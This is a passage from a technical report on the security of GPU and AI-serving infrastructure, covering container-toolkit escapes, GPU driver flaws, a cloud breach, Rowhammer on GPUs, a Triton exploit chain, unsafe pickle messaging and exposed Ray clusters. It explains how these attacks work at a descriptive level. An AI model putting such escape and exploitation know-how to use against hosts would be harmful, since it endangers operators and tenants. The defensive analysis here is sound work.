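| CVE-2024-0132 | Paths in the image still led where they had at the check | Root on the host | 1.16.2, incomplete | Legacy; CDI safe |
| CVE-2025-23359 | The same, after the incomplete patch | Root on the host | 1.17.4 stopped mounting the image's compatibility libraries by default | Legacy; CDI safe; 1.17.4 affected only if the operator restores the old behaviour |
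| CVE-2025-23266 | Environment variables from the image were harmless to a hook | Root on the host | 1.17.8 gave each hook its own variables | CDI only before 1.17.5; both modes from 1.17.5 to 1.17.7 |
| CVE-2026-24260 | Something stayed the same between check and use; details undisclosed | Undisclosed, but the rating implies access beyond the container | 1.19.1, method undisclosed | Undisclosed |

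### How many systems were at risk

Wiz said in the title of its first announcement that the 2024 flaw affected "over 35% of cloud environments". It didn't explain there how it arrived at the number, and Trend Micro reported the researchers' estimate as 33%. For the 2025 flaw, SC Media reports that Wiz analysed more than 100,000 public cloud environments and predicted that about 37% of them could be vulnerable.

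Both figures are best read as estimates of how common the vulnerable software was. To exploit it, an attacker also needs a host that will run an image the attacker controls. If a company runs only images it has built itself, an outsider would first have to tamper with those images or trick an employee into running another one, even if every GPU machine has the vulnerable toolkit. Wiz similarly says that the urgency of patching depends on a company's architecture and how far it trusts its images.

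In a hypothetical set of 1,000 environments, 370 contain a vulnerable version. If one in ten of those 370 runs images from outsiders, 37 are open to direct attack, or 3.7% of the total. If one in a hundred does, about four are.

It is also unclear what Wiz counted as an "environment". A company with one forgotten GPU machine may count the same as a company with thousands of GPU machines. The 2025 flaw affected toolkit versions before 1.17.5 or not depending on the toolkit's mode, and neither Wiz's post nor SC Media's report explains whether the 37% accounts for this. For these reasons, the rise from 35% to 37% is not evidence that the problem grew.

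Wiz sells cloud security software, and in its posts on both flaws it tells customers how to use its product to find vulnerable machines. Wiz benefits from high figures, so readers have reason to want the method behind them. This commercial interest casts no doubt on the flaws themselves, which NVIDIA confirmed and patched.

The percentages can also understate the problem, because a provider that rents GPUs to thousands of customers may count as a single environment. Those customers would lose their data if another tenant escaped onto a host they share, even if they had no copy of the toolkit in their own cloud accounts.

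### Evidence of real attacks

The published evidence about these four flaws comes from researchers' tests, and the main sources describe no victims. According to GCVE, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, noted in April 2025 that a proof of concept existed for CVE-2025-23359 but recorded no active exploitation. CISA listed exploitation of CVE-2025-23266 as "none" on 18 July 2025, but that was only a day after Wiz published a working exploit, so the entry is weak evidence of what attackers did later. OpenCVE shows no known exploitation of CVE-2026-24260 and, as of August 2026, no entry for it in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities.

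According to GCVE's records, EPSS estimated the chance of exploitation within 30 days at about 3.7% for CVE-2025-23359 in November 2026 and 3.3% for CVE-2025-23266 in late October.

The lack of reported attacks is limited evidence that none have occurred. An attacker with root on a host can delete its logs, and a provider that discovers an escape may tell only the affected customers.

### Why these flaws recur

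The four flaws have a similar cause to three less serious ones from the same period. Tenable's *NVIDIA Container Toolkit < 1.16.2 Multiple Vulnerabilities* describes CVE-2024-0133, which let a malicious image create empty files on the host. CVE-2024-0134 involved links that led out of the container. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-23267* describes a link-handling flaw in another of the toolkit's hooks, which could lead to data tampering or a crash but not code execution.

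The program runc, which creates containers for Docker and Kubernetes, has had similar flaws, although many more people use and inspect it than the toolkit. In November 2025 its maintainers fixed several vulnerabilities that allowed container escapes. CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025) explains that in one of them an attacker could replace a file that runc expected with a symbolic link, and runc would then mount a sensitive part of the kernel's interface in the container. Another, CVE-2025-52881, could redirect runc's writes to kernel settings, which could crash the host or let the attacker escape the container. It also bypassed the checks of Linux's access-control systems.

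Part of the reason is that a path is only a name, and a program that looks up the same name twice may get two different files. It is safer to open the file once, check it, and keep using the open file instead of looking up the name again. An open file used this way is close to the capabilities that Hardy recommended. But developers have to use this method at every step, including in the older libraries and system tools that their program calls, because looking up the name again even once brings back the risk of getting a different file.

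NVIDIA has also tried to limit what a malicious image can do through a hook. Its release notes show that version 1.17.5 changed how one hook runs a system tool from the host, and version 1.17.7 put that hook in isolated namespaces. Neither change prevented the 2026 race condition, although it may be in a different part of the toolkit.

The underlying difficulty is that the container must be prepared before its restrictions apply, and this involves handling files that the tenant designed. Every feature that reads from the image during preparation gives developers another chance to make the same mistake. With forward compatibility, for example, mounting the image's libraries caused the first flaw, and the first patch could be bypassed. NVIDIA then turned the feature off by default, which was its surest repair. One release later, it brought the feature back in a different form, and the new hook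 exposed legacy mode to CVE-2025-23266.

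## GPU drivers, the kernel and the hardware below the container

Even a flawless NVIDIA Container Toolkit must connect each GPU container to the driver, which runs in the same host kernel that enforces the container's limits. A tenant who can take over the driver does not need a mistake in how the runtime built the container.

### How a container reaches the driver

A Linux program uses a GPU through *device files*, which look like ordinary files but connect the program to a driver. The toolkit adds these files to the container. The program opens one and sends the driver numbered commands called *ioctls*, for example to reserve memory on the card or submit work. These commands usually include a block of data, which the driver reads and acts on with the kernel's privileges.

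NVIDIA intends these commands for its own closed-source libraries, which normally sit between an application and the driver, but most of them are open to ordinary users. A tenant can write a program that skips the libraries and sends the driver values they would never send, so the driver has to check everything itself. Quarkslab, a security company, found two bugs in the open-source version of the driver's kernel modules, which NVIDIA now recommends for servers as well as consumer cards. It showed that a process without special privileges could use the bugs to read and write the kernel's memory. An attacker who can write to that memory can change the kernel's records of which processes run as root and which files each process may see.

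A larger driver interface is riskier because each command adds kernel code that handles a tenant's input. Suppose, for illustration, that each command has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance a year of letting an attacker in. By the earlier formula for a stack of components, a driver with 500 commands would have a 4.9% chance overall, and one with 50 would have a 0.5% chance. Removing unneeded commands therefore helps even if nobody knows which ones are faulty.

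The usual container protections narrow this interface only a little. An operator can't block all ioctls, because the GPU would stop working. The kernel's seccomp filter can allow or refuse ioctls by command number, but it can't inspect the attached data, which may contain the malicious values.

The reach of a driver flaw depends on which kernel the driver runs in. If a provider gives each tenant a virtual machine and a whole GPU, the driver runs in the VM's kernel, and a flaw in it exposes only that VM. Providers can also divide one GPU among several VMs with NVIDIA's vGPU software, whose manager runs on the host and serves all of them. eSecurity Planet's *Nvidia GPU Driver Flaws Enable Privilege Escalation Across Platforms* describes a flaw in that manager, CVE-2025-33220, that might let a malicious VM compromise the hypervisor. It also covers CVE-2025-33219, an arithmetic error in the driver's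 Linux kernel module that affected four driver branches.

### What 98 flaws in one bulletin mean

On 30 September 2026, NVIDIA disclosed 114 flaws in its GPU display driver and vGPU software. The display driver, which also runs on servers without screens, accounted for 98 of them. According to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026), NVIDIA rated 63 of the 98 as high severity and 35 as medium, and the vGPU software also had critical flaws. Many of the flaws were mistakes in handling memory, such as writing outside the intended area or using memory after releasing it. Possible effects included code execution, higher privileges and information leaks.

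Some later reports mention only five high-severity flaws in the same bulletin. Those reports probably list only some of the high-severity flaws, since Security NEXT's two categories add up to the full 98.

The count of 98 fixed flaws is a poor measure of risk. It covers both Windows and Linux, and which flaws apply depends on the setup, so no single host had them all. An attacker also needs only one usable flaw, so a host without the update might have been just as easy to break into with half as many. The count also includes only flaws that somebody found and NVIDIA fixed. A company that searches its code harder will publish longer bulletins, but its driver may be safer than one with few known flaws and many undiscovered ones.

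The bulletin's single update fixes so many errors in code that runs with the kernel's privileges that more probably remain. Operators should expect to install driver updates regularly, which means stopping any programs that are using the GPUs.

### The breach at NHN Cloud

The toolkit flaws in the previous section have no publicly known victims, but the breach at NHN Cloud, one of South Korea's largest cloud providers, has millions of victims. The company runs the country's national AI data centre in Gwangju, and its more than 7,200 customers include the Bank of Korea and government bodies.

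NHN Cloud announced on 6 December 2026 that attackers had used flaws in NVIDIA GPU drivers to break into containers in its Gwangju region and had installed malware, according to ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026). The company found malware on some of its hypervisors. It also found traces of communication between outside systems and some customers' virtual servers on a compromised hypervisor.

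NHN Cloud dates the first attempt to about 5:25 a.m. on 29 November. Antipov (2026) reports in *Удар по фундаменту ИИ. Через драйверы NVIDIA взломали национальный ИИ-центр Южной Кореи* that the company was still working out when the attackers got in. It confirmed the breach on 5 December, then blocked the attackers' addresses, isolated the machines they had used, withdrew access rights that might have leaked and shut off the programming interface of a compromised management tool. It restored customers' access to the interface in all regions on the morning of 7 December.

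At first, NHN Cloud had no confirmation that personal data had been taken. Then on 8 December, NHN Payco, a payment company in the same group, announced the theft of information about some 5.7 million users and 360,000 merchants. Payco didn't name the infrastructure provider the attackers had breached, but 김 (2026), in *NHN클라우드 해킹에 간편결제 '페이코'도 털렸다, 악성 프로그램 공격에 570만 명 개인정보 유출*, points out that both companies date the start of the attack to 29 November. Payco says the attackers exploited a software flaw to gain administrator rights, installed malware in the area that manages the servers, and took the data between about 2 p.m. and 6 p.m. on 5 December.

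By 9 December, NHN Cloud itself believed that the breach had spread from Gwangju to its data centre in Pangyo and led to the leak at Payco, according to *NHN클라우드 해킹에…고객사 ‘연쇄 경고등’* (차, 2026). *NHN페이코 해킹의 경고…클라우드 뚫리면 고객사도 위험하다* (권, 2026), a news agency report from the same day, also describes the spread to Pangyo.

Encryption limited the damage at Payco. The stolen names, addresses, phone numbers and account numbers were encrypted, as were the national registration numbers and identity-card images of some users. Birth dates, sex and nationality were not. The attackers did not get the decryption keys, according to the company's statement in The Korea Times' *Personal info of some 5.7 mil. digital wallet service users breached* (2026). If that is true, the encrypted data stayed protected even after it was stolen. Encryption might have failed too, because someone who controls a hypervisor can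 usually read the memory of the virtual machines on it, including any keys in use there.

Much of the attack is still unexplained. KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* (2026) lists the details missing on 7 December: the CVE identifier, the driver version, the privileges the attackers needed, the malware's name, the number of affected customer systems and the route from the container to the hypervisors. Nobody has published how the attackers crossed from Gwangju to Pangyo either. 차 mentions a suggestion that they may have used ARTEX, an AI tool for penetration testing.

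The order of events is also odd, because an attacker normally exploits a driver flaw from a program already running on the machine. Such a flaw is therefore more useful for escaping a container than for getting into one. The attackers may first have rented a GPU, stolen an account or broken into a customer's application. *英伟达GPU，被曝存在安全漏洞* (2026), a summary from China's state broadcaster, 央视, describes them using the driver flaws to break into the hypervisors. This account is easier to understand but leaves out the container.

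Two explanations fit the known facts. In the first, the containers ran directly on physical hosts, and a driver flaw gave the attackers control of the host's kernel and, with it, the hypervisor. In the second, the containers ran inside virtual machines, and the flaw gave control of only one VM. The attackers would then have needed something else, such as a stolen credential for the management tool, to reach the hypervisors. NHN Cloud's decision to withdraw access rights and shut off the tool's interface fits the second explanation slightly better, but a company might take the same steps in either case. Under both explanations, a driver flaw on a host in Gwangju would not by itself have given access to Pangyo. The attackers needed a connection or credential that worked at both sites, or a separate way into Pangyo.

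Prompt patching could have stopped the attack if the flaw was among the 98 in the September bulletin, because NVIDIA's fix had been available for 60 days when the attack began. If NVIDIA didn't know about the flaw, only another barrier could have stopped the attack. No published evidence connects the breach to the bulletin.

### PwnEscape: a flaw in the host's networking code

Other parts of the kernel besides the GPU driver handle tenants' input. PwnEscape, a flaw in the Linux kernel's networking code, became public in October 2026. Paulos Yibelo of the security firm pwn.ai found it during a security challenge run by Vercel, a cloud company. Vercel runs each customer's code in a small virtual machine instead of relying on container isolation, but the host's kernel still has to process the network packets that the VM sends.

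Those packets can include instructions for calculating a checksum, a number used to detect transmission errors. The host followed those instructions without properly checking which part of the packet they pointed to. The fix adds that check in five places. Michael Tsirkin of Red Hat, who wrote the fix, describes it as an extra layer of defence and says a fuller check is still to come.

In Yibelo's test of Vercel's live service, each packet could carry about 32 bytes of the host's memory back to the VM, for as long as the VM kept sending. Reading a gigabyte this way would take at least 31 million packets, or about five minutes at a hypothetical 100,000 packets a second. On his own machines, set up to match Vercel's, he also crashed a host and gained administrator control of one. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) quotes him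 as saying that the lab result was not a claim about any company's live systems.

Vercel stated that nobody in the challenge had demonstrated reading a customer's files, secrets or application data. This is consistent with the memory leak, since a host's memory holds many other things, but it doesn't show that customer data was out of reach. The kernel's maintainers rated the flaw 9.3. An attacker must already be running code in a VM on the host, but cloud services sell that access. As of mid-October, there were no reports of real attacks.

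Yibelo's team used the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol as its main reasoning engine, while people directed the search and tested the results. Such tools make it riskier to assume that a flaw deep in the kernel will stay hidden because few people have the skill to find it.

### Rowhammer and GPUThor

Rowhammer attacks exploit a physical weakness in memory chips, so they don't need a software bug. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, in rows packed closely together. When a program accesses one row repeatedly, the disturbance can drain charge from a neighbouring row and flip some of its bits. The program accesses only memory it has permission to use, so the driver's access checks don't stop the attack. But the neighbouring row may hold another tenant's model, or the tables that determine which memory each program can access.

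In 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated the first such attack on an NVIDIA GPU, an RTX A6000. The attack flipped only 16 bits per gigabyte, and turning on error-correcting code (ECC), the defence NVIDIA recommended, stopped it. ECC stores extra bits with each chunk of data so that the hardware can detect and repair errors.

The same team's GPUThor, from August 2026, is a far stronger attack. Modern memory refreshes rows whose neighbours are accessed unusually often, and attackers try to overwhelm that protection by accessing decoy rows. GPUThor accesses the row next to its target much more often than the decoys, whereas earlier GPU attacks accessed both about equally often. The researchers attacked four sections of memory for 24 hours each on four workstation cards, the RTX A6000, A5000, A4500 and A4000. With ECC off, they flipped between 72,000 and 377,000 bits per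 gigabyte.

The higher rate allows bit flips to get past ECC. On these cards, ECC can correct one wrong bit in a chunk and detect two, but three can look like a different, correctable error, which leads the hardware to correct the data wrongly. If flips land at random in a gigabyte divided into 16-byte chunks, the chance that any two of 16 flips share a chunk is about one in half a million, while 377,000 flips would produce roughly a thousand such pairs. In tests with ECC off, the researchers found 387 chunks with two flips and two chunks with three flips.

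They then turned ECC on and attacked one section of an RTX A6000's memory for a day. The card detected 11 errors that it could not correct and missed one other. Each detected error stopped every program on the card until someone reset it, so an attacker can at least repeatedly interrupt other users' work on a shared GPU. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reports that the team also gained root on the host of an RTX A6000 by reusing code from an earlier attack.

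All four cards use GDDR6 memory. NVIDIA's main data-centre GPUs for AI, such as the A100 and H100, use HBM instead, and GPUThor has not been shown to affect them. Some smaller data-centre cards, including the A10 and L4, also use GDDR6. The researchers did not report these cards as vulnerable, but operators who run them have more reason to be careful than those who run HBM cards.

### How practical each attack is

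| Route | What the attacker needs first | Strongest result so far | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU driver flaw | A program on a machine with an unpatched driver | A real breach at NHN Cloud, though the route to the hypervisors is unknown | Driver updates; a separate kernel for each tenant |
| PwnEscape | A VM on a host with an unpatched kernel | Memory read in a live service; control of a host in the lab | Kernel updates |
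| GPUThor | A program on a vulnerable card, and hours of access | Root on a workstation host in the lab | Error monitoring; no sharing of cards between tenants |

For an attacker who rents GPUs, driver flaws are probably the most practical of the three. Renting the GPU gives them the necessary access, and NVIDIA regularly discloses new flaws in its bulletins. PwnEscape requires no more access and works against tenants in separate VMs, which makes it more dangerous on an unpatched host. But it is a single flaw, and once a host is updated, an attacker would have to find another.

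GPUThor is much slower than the other two and easier to notice. In the test with ECC on, the card reported 11 errors and missed one, so an operator watching the error counters could remove the tenant after the first few. That ratio is uncertain because it comes from one day's test on one card. But the weakness is in the memory chips, so an operator can't simply patch it as they could the other two.

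What to fix first therefore depends on the machine. There is little evidence that GPUThor threatens a provider that rents out H100s, but such a provider has strong reasons to update its drivers and kernels quickly. A university that lets students share an RTX A6000 should take GPUThor more seriously. Letting students use the card one at a time would protect other students' running jobs. It would not protect the host, because untrusted code can also attack a machine that has only one user at a time, the researchers warn.

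## Inference servers and model loading

Most of the attacks on drivers, kernels and memory chips start from a program the attacker is already running on the machine. A tenant can run one by paying for access, but an outsider has to break in first. An inference server is an obvious place to try because it accepts requests from people its operator may know nothing about.

The server is also worth attacking for the model and prompts in its memory. Many servers fetch their models from online storage when they start, so the container often has a storage credential as well. If that credential can read only the one model, it gives the attacker nothing new, but if it can read the whole store, the attacker gets every model in it. If it can also write, the attacker can replace a model that other servers will load later.

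The attacker still needs a container escape to get from the server to the host, and some known escapes don't work from inside a running server. For example, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaws of 2024 and 2025 required a malicious image, and an attacker who breaks into someone else's server didn't choose its image. The GPU driver is a more likely target because the server needs access to it to run the model.

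### A chain of flaws in Triton

Triton Inference Server is NVIDIA's open-source server for models from many frameworks. It passes each request to a *backend*, a component that runs models from one framework. In August 2025, Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* described how someone without an account could take over the server through its Python backend. Several other backends use the Python backend internally, so an operator could be at risk without having chosen to use it.

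The backend has one process that handles requests and another that runs the model's code. They exchange data through *shared memory*, a region that both can open by name. The name includes a long random string, so an outsider couldn't realistically guess it.

The first flaw exposed the region's full name in an error message. If an attacker sent a very large request, the backend failed to enlarge the region, and the attacker received this message.

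The second weakness was in a public feature that lets a client place large inputs in its own shared memory region and give Triton the region's name, which avoids sending the data over the network. Triton did not check whether the region belonged to the client. An attacker could therefore supply the leaked name, and Triton would read inputs from its own private memory and write results there. This let the attacker read and change that memory through requests that looked normal.

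The private region also held messages and control data that the two processes relied on. According to Wiz, an attacker could corrupt this data or forge messages to gain full control of the server. The researchers withheld the details of this last step.

Checking who owned the region would have been the best single fix, because it would have made the leaked name useless. Removing the name from the error message would also have broken this chain, but any other message or log that revealed the name would have restored it. Like Hardy's compiler, Triton was a confused deputy that used its own authority over the private region for a client that had none.

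Going by the official descriptions, CVE-2025-23320 is the leak, and the other two identifiers cover an out-of-bounds memory write and an out-of-bounds read. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23320* (2025) scores the leak 7.5, and its *CVE-2025-23319* (2025) scores the write 8.1. *CVE-2025-23334*, from Hungary's national cybersecurity institute (NKI), scores the read only 5.9 because the attack is considered difficult. But the leaked name removes part of that difficulty, and the CVSS formula would give the same flaw 7.5 if the attack were easy.

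Wiz reported the chain on 15 May 2025, and NVIDIA released the fix, version 25.07, 81 days later, on 4 August. GCVE (2025) shows that CISA knew of no exploitation on 6 August, but two days after the release was too early for this to mean much. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) lists other flaws fixed in the same update, including a memory error that attackers could trigger with crafted web requests. This error might also lead to code execution, and NVIDIA does not describe it as requiring a second flaw. An operator who blocked Wiz's chain without updating would therefore still have been at risk.

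An attacker who controls Triton can copy its models, read users' data and change the answers they receive. Wiz also warns that the server could be a starting point for attacks on the rest of the company's network. To control the host, though, the attacker would still need a container escape, unless the operator had run Triton directly on the host as root.

### Pickled messages and copied code

Large models often need several GPUs or machines, so an inference framework divides the work among processes that send each other messages. To send an object from its memory, a process has to *serialize* it, or turn it into a sequence of bytes. The receiving process *deserializes* the bytes to rebuild the object.

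Python's pickle format can describe almost any Python object, whereas a simpler format such as JSON can describe only basic things like numbers, text and lists. Rebuilding some objects involves calling a function, so pickled data can name a function and the values to pass to it, and Python calls that function while loading the data. An attacker who writes the data can choose a function that runs commands on the machine. Inspecting the rebuilt object afterwards doesn't prevent the attack, because the function has already run.

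In 2024, researchers at the security company Oligo found that Meta's Llama Stack accepted pickled messages over the network without checking who had sent them. It used ZeroMQ, a messaging library whose Python version has a function that receives and unpickles a message in one step. Oligo's *ShadowMQ* reports that the researchers then found nearly identical code in other frameworks, because developers had copied whole files between projects. The vulnerable file in SGLang began with the words "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's Max Server borrowed code from both.

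| Project | Identifier | Response by November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Made a newer, safe engine the default |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Added a check that the sender has a secret key |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with msgpack, a simpler format |
| SGLang | None | Incomplete fixes |
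| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | None | No fix |

The same design error received four identifiers because each project had its own copy of the code and needed its own repair. Copying also hides the connection between projects, because a pasted file adds no dependency to Cesarano and Monperrus's graph of which projects use which others. Checking SGLang's dependencies for known flaws would not have linked SGLang to the flaw in vLLM.

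Copied code also weakens the case for using different servers. A company might run both vLLM and SGLang so that a single flaw could not affect all its servers, but both would have had this one. The developers copied the code here, but even the separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment shared faults.

The repairs protect against different things. With JSON or msgpack, an attacker can forge a message containing wrong data but can't choose which function Python calls. TensorRT-LLM's check uses an HMAC, a code that a sender can calculate only with the secret key. This stops attackers who don't have the key, but one who takes over a process that has it can probably still send harmful messages to the other processes. DigiconAsia reports that vLLM's older engine remains vulnerable, so an operator who switches back to it restores the flaw.

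The severity scores are little help in comparing these cases because the same flaw can have different scores. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) lists both 6.3 and 9.3 for the flaw in Meta's code. For TensorRT-LLM, DigiconAsia gives 8.8 and Oligo gives 9.3. The danger to a particular server depends more on whether an attacker can reach the connection that carries traffic between its parts, which users never need to access.

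Oligo Security found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, some of which clearly belonged to production inference servers. The researchers searched for the greeting that ZeroMQ sends at the start of a connection. Any program that uses the library sends this greeting, even if it doesn't use pickle, so the number of vulnerable inference servers could be far smaller. Oligo demonstrated working attacks on TensorRT-LLM and Max Server but reported no victims.

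A successful attacker would have the permissions of the process that unpickled the message, and could access its share of the model and any user data that passed through it. The attacker could probably spread to the other machines serving that model if they had the same weakness. To control any of the hosts, the attacker would again need a container escape or a server running as root outside a container.

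### Model files and safetensors

Developers have long used pickle to store PyTorch models. Loading a pickle file can run code with all the server's permissions, so loading a stranger's model is as risky as running a stranger's program. A firewall that blocks incoming connections doesn't prevent this attack, because the attacker only needs to get someone to load the file.

Hugging Face's safetensors format removes this danger from the file that holds a model's weights. The file contains the weights and a short description of their names, types and dimensions. It cannot specify a function call, so loading it only copies numbers into memory. Converting an old pickle file to safetensors can still be dangerous, because the converter normally has to load the pickle first. Anyone who converts files from strangers should do it on an isolated machine that holds no credentials.

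Some models include their own Python code as well as weights, and a framework runs that code if the operator allows it. Triton's Python backend is designed to run such code, so a malicious model for that backend doesn't need to exploit pickle. The program that reads a safetensors file could also contain a memory error, although the format's simplicity makes this less likely.

The format also can't show whether somebody has altered the weights to make the model give harmful answers. NVIDIA's *Security Considerations*, a guide for developers of AI agents, suggests using only signed models from trusted sources. A signature lets the operator check who signed the file and whether anyone has changed it since. Like a signature on a software package, it doesn't prove that the file was safe when it was signed.

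Loading models only from safetensors files would not have prevented ShadowMQ, because the vulnerable servers unpickled messages sent between running processes, including messages from untrusted senders.

### Ray and the ShadowRay campaigns

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads Python programs across a cluster of machines, and companies use it to train and serve models. Users submit code as jobs, which Ray runs on the cluster. Ray's *Security* warns that anyone who can access the ports of its dashboard or job service can run any code on the cluster. An attacker with this access does not need to exploit a memory error or forge a message.

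Ray's maintainers say operators must provide security from outside, by placing the cluster on a controlled network and running only trusted code. Ray doesn't try to isolate jobs from each other, so the maintainers recommend separate clusters for work that needs isolation. The missing login is listed as CVE-2023-48022, but the maintainers dispute that it is a vulnerability. They released no patch for it, so for years operators had no fixed version to install.

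*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes two campaigns against Ray clusters that were open to the internet. Oligo, where Lumelsky and Elbaz work, made the first public in March 2024. By then attackers had compromised thousands of servers, which they used to mine cryptocurrency and steal data. Different attackers ran the second campaign, which Oligo discovered in November 2025 and which may have begun in September 2024. They submitted jobs to unprotected clusters and then used Ray's scheduler to run their malware on every machine. They also used compromised clusters to search the internet for new victims.

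One compromised cluster had more than a thousand machines and would cost over $3 million a year to rent. The attackers limited their use of its processors to about 60% to avoid notice. On various victims' systems they could see models, source code and users' requests, and they stole passwords for a production database. One server had access to a network drive with 240 gigabytes of compressed code, models and datasets.

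On some machines, the attackers also added their own login key to the root account. If Ray was running directly on the host, they controlled it without needing another flaw, but if Ray was running in a container, they had root only inside the container and still needed to escape. Lumelsky and Elbaz don't specify which setup these machines used. Either way, the attackers could already run code throughout the cluster, which may be more useful to them than full control of one host.

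The article reports more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, but Oligo had confirmed only some of them as vulnerable or compromised, and some were honeypots, decoys set up to attract attackers. The figure also conflicts with the article's claim of tenfold growth from a few thousand, which would give tens of thousands. Oligo sells protection against such attacks, so it benefits from a large number. Its evidence for the break-ins is much stronger than its evidence for the count, since it includes the attackers' code and the job histories of compromised clusters.

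Three days after that article, Saglam (2025) announced in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* that Ray could now require a token, a secret string that works like a password. Saglam, writing for Anyscale, the company that develops Ray, acknowledged that relying on network access had been "not ideal for shared or cloud-hosted deployments". At first, operators had to turn the feature on, according to Ray's *Token Authentication*.

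According to Ray's newer documentation, version 2.59 turns on token authentication by default for local clusters, and version 2.61 extends this to all clusters. In 2.59, an operator who starts a cluster from the command line without a token gets a warning, but the cluster still starts unprotected.

All users of a Ray cluster share one token, which doesn't expire. The token keeps strangers out, but anyone who has it can still run code on the whole cluster. Ray also sends the token unencrypted unless the operator adds encryption, so someone who can watch the network can steal it. Ray's maintainers still tell operators to isolate the network.

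### Flaws, misconfigurations and unsafe defaults

On 27 October 2026, NVIDIA disclosed a similar weakness in its own NeMo Agent Toolkit, a missing authentication check tracked as CVE-2026-65145. Developers use the toolkit to build agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with other software. Security NEXT's *NVIDIAのAIエージェント開発支援ツールに深刻な脆弱性* (2026) reports that the flaw received the maximum CVSS score, 10.0, and was fixed in version 1.9.0. NVIDIA had fixed a second flaw from the same advisory, rated 8.4, in version 1.7.0, so an operator who updated only to that version would have remained exposed to the more severe flaw.

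A vulnerability scores 10.0 under CVSS 3.1 only if it has a changed scope and is easy to exploit over a network without an account or any action by a victim. That score doesn't necessarily mean an attacker gets control of the host. According to NVIDIA's guide, agents built with the toolkit can connect to file systems, databases and other services. An attacker who can run code in the toolkit could probably use those connections with the agent's permissions. To reach the host, the attacker would need a container escape or an agent that already had permission to run commands there.

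NVIDIA has assigned identifiers to other cases of missing authentication. One is CVE-2026-24229 in TensorRT-LLM, which INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24229* (2026) scores 7.3. An attacker could read or change a cluster's internal state by sending requests to the component that coordinates its work. Another, rated 8.1 by NVIDIA, was in NemoClaw, which runs AI agents in sandboxes. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* explains that the weakness was in the inference service beneath the sandbox, which the sandbox's restrictions did not protect.

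Elsewhere, NVIDIA takes much the same position as Ray's maintainers. Its *Security for NeMo Platform* warns that the platform is "not intended to be internet-facing" and makes users responsible for adding authentication. Its *Security Policy* for a voice-agent server says the server has no login and accepts connections on every network interface by default. The policy advises putting an authenticating proxy in front of the server for any use beyond a single machine.

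Whether a missing login counts as a flaw depends partly on what the vendor promised. Ray's maintainers can reasonably argue that theirs was not a programming error, because Ray is supposed to run the code that users send it and the documentation clearly describes the danger. An operator who puts Ray's job service on the open internet has made a configuration mistake, as has one who exposes containerd's control interface.

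Ray's developers also chose what happens when a company accidentally exposes a cluster to the internet. Suppose that 10,000 companies run Ray and 2% of them make this mistake. Without authentication, all 200 clusters are open to attack. If Ray requires a token by default and 5% of companies turn the requirement off, only 10 clusters are both exposed and unprotected, provided the two mistakes are unrelated. They may well be related, since a company that is careless about its network may also be careless about logins. But even if half of the 200 companies turned the requirement off, the default would still protect the other 100.

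"Unsafe default" is therefore the best description of Ray before the change. The most useful repair was to change that default, which only Ray's developers could do for everyone. The NeMo Agent Toolkit case is easier to classify because NVIDIA accepted that the check should have been there and added it. Operators could then install a fixed version, whereas Ray's users went two years without an update that would clear the vulnerability identifier their scanners could report.

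## Software packages and build pipelines

An attacker can also get code into an inference server without sending it a request. The server's operator regularly installs third-party software, much of it from public repositories such as the Python Package Index (PyPI). Anyone who can change one of those packages may be able to run code on the operator's machines, even if every port is closed and authentication works correctly.

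### How one package brings in many others

A Python project lists the packages it needs, often with a range of acceptable versions. A package manager, usually pip, picks an acceptable version of each one, normally the newest. It then reads that package's own list and does the same for each entry, continuing until nothing is missing. A package installed only because another package needs it is called a transitive dependency.

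Suppose a team builds a chatbot with an agent framework that depends on LiteLLM, a library for calling models from many providers through one interface. The team now has LiteLLM on its servers, perhaps without knowing it. If neither the team nor the framework's developers have pinned an exact version, the next installation may include a newer version that nobody on the team has reviewed.

Like the libraries in an inference server, each of these packages normally has every permission of the program that imports it, because an operating system gives permissions to processes, not packages. If a date-formatting package tries to open a password file, the system checks only whether the process may open that file. It can't identify which package made the request, and Python has no reliable barrier between packages either.

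Some packages also run code while pip installs them, with the permissions of whoever started pip. On a developer's laptop, that code can usually access all the developer's files. On a server that builds software, it may be able to publish new versions of that software.

### The 48-project measurement

Cesarano and Monperrus began their measurement with a list of the jobs that an AI system needs software for, such as managing a training run or storing models. They used a language model to suggest open-source projects for each job, and kept a project only if a primary source, such as an AI lab's engineering blog, documented its use in production. They then checked that every job had at least one project and chose a specific release of each project.

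The resulting 48 projects contain 82.6 million lines of code. Tracing their 4,664 direct dependencies through six package systems, including those for Python, JavaScript and Go, led to the total of 11,508 packages and added 309 million lines, nearly four for each line in the projects themselves. At most 4,664 of the packages are direct dependencies, so at least 6,844, or 59%, were included only because another package needed them.

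The 48 projects are a representative set, not any one company's deployment. A real service would use some of them together with others, so its total could be much lower or higher. The count also leaves out some software that every deployment needs. Cesarano and Monperrus did not follow the indirect dependencies of C and C++ components, and their graph omits links that exist only while a program runs, such as the one between a framework and the GPU driver. The graph therefore includes few connections to the host software with the most privilege.

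The dependency graph can also omit build tools. It shows the packages that a project declares, but a project may run a tool while preparing a release without declaring it as a dependency. In March 2026, attackers used such a tool to get into LiteLLM.

### Accidental flaws and malicious code

The flaws in Triton and the NVIDIA Container Toolkit were mistakes. A mistake in a package does no harm until an attacker finds a way to trigger it, often by sending the program a particular kind of input. Malicious code can do harm without this step because its author wrote it to run on other people's machines.

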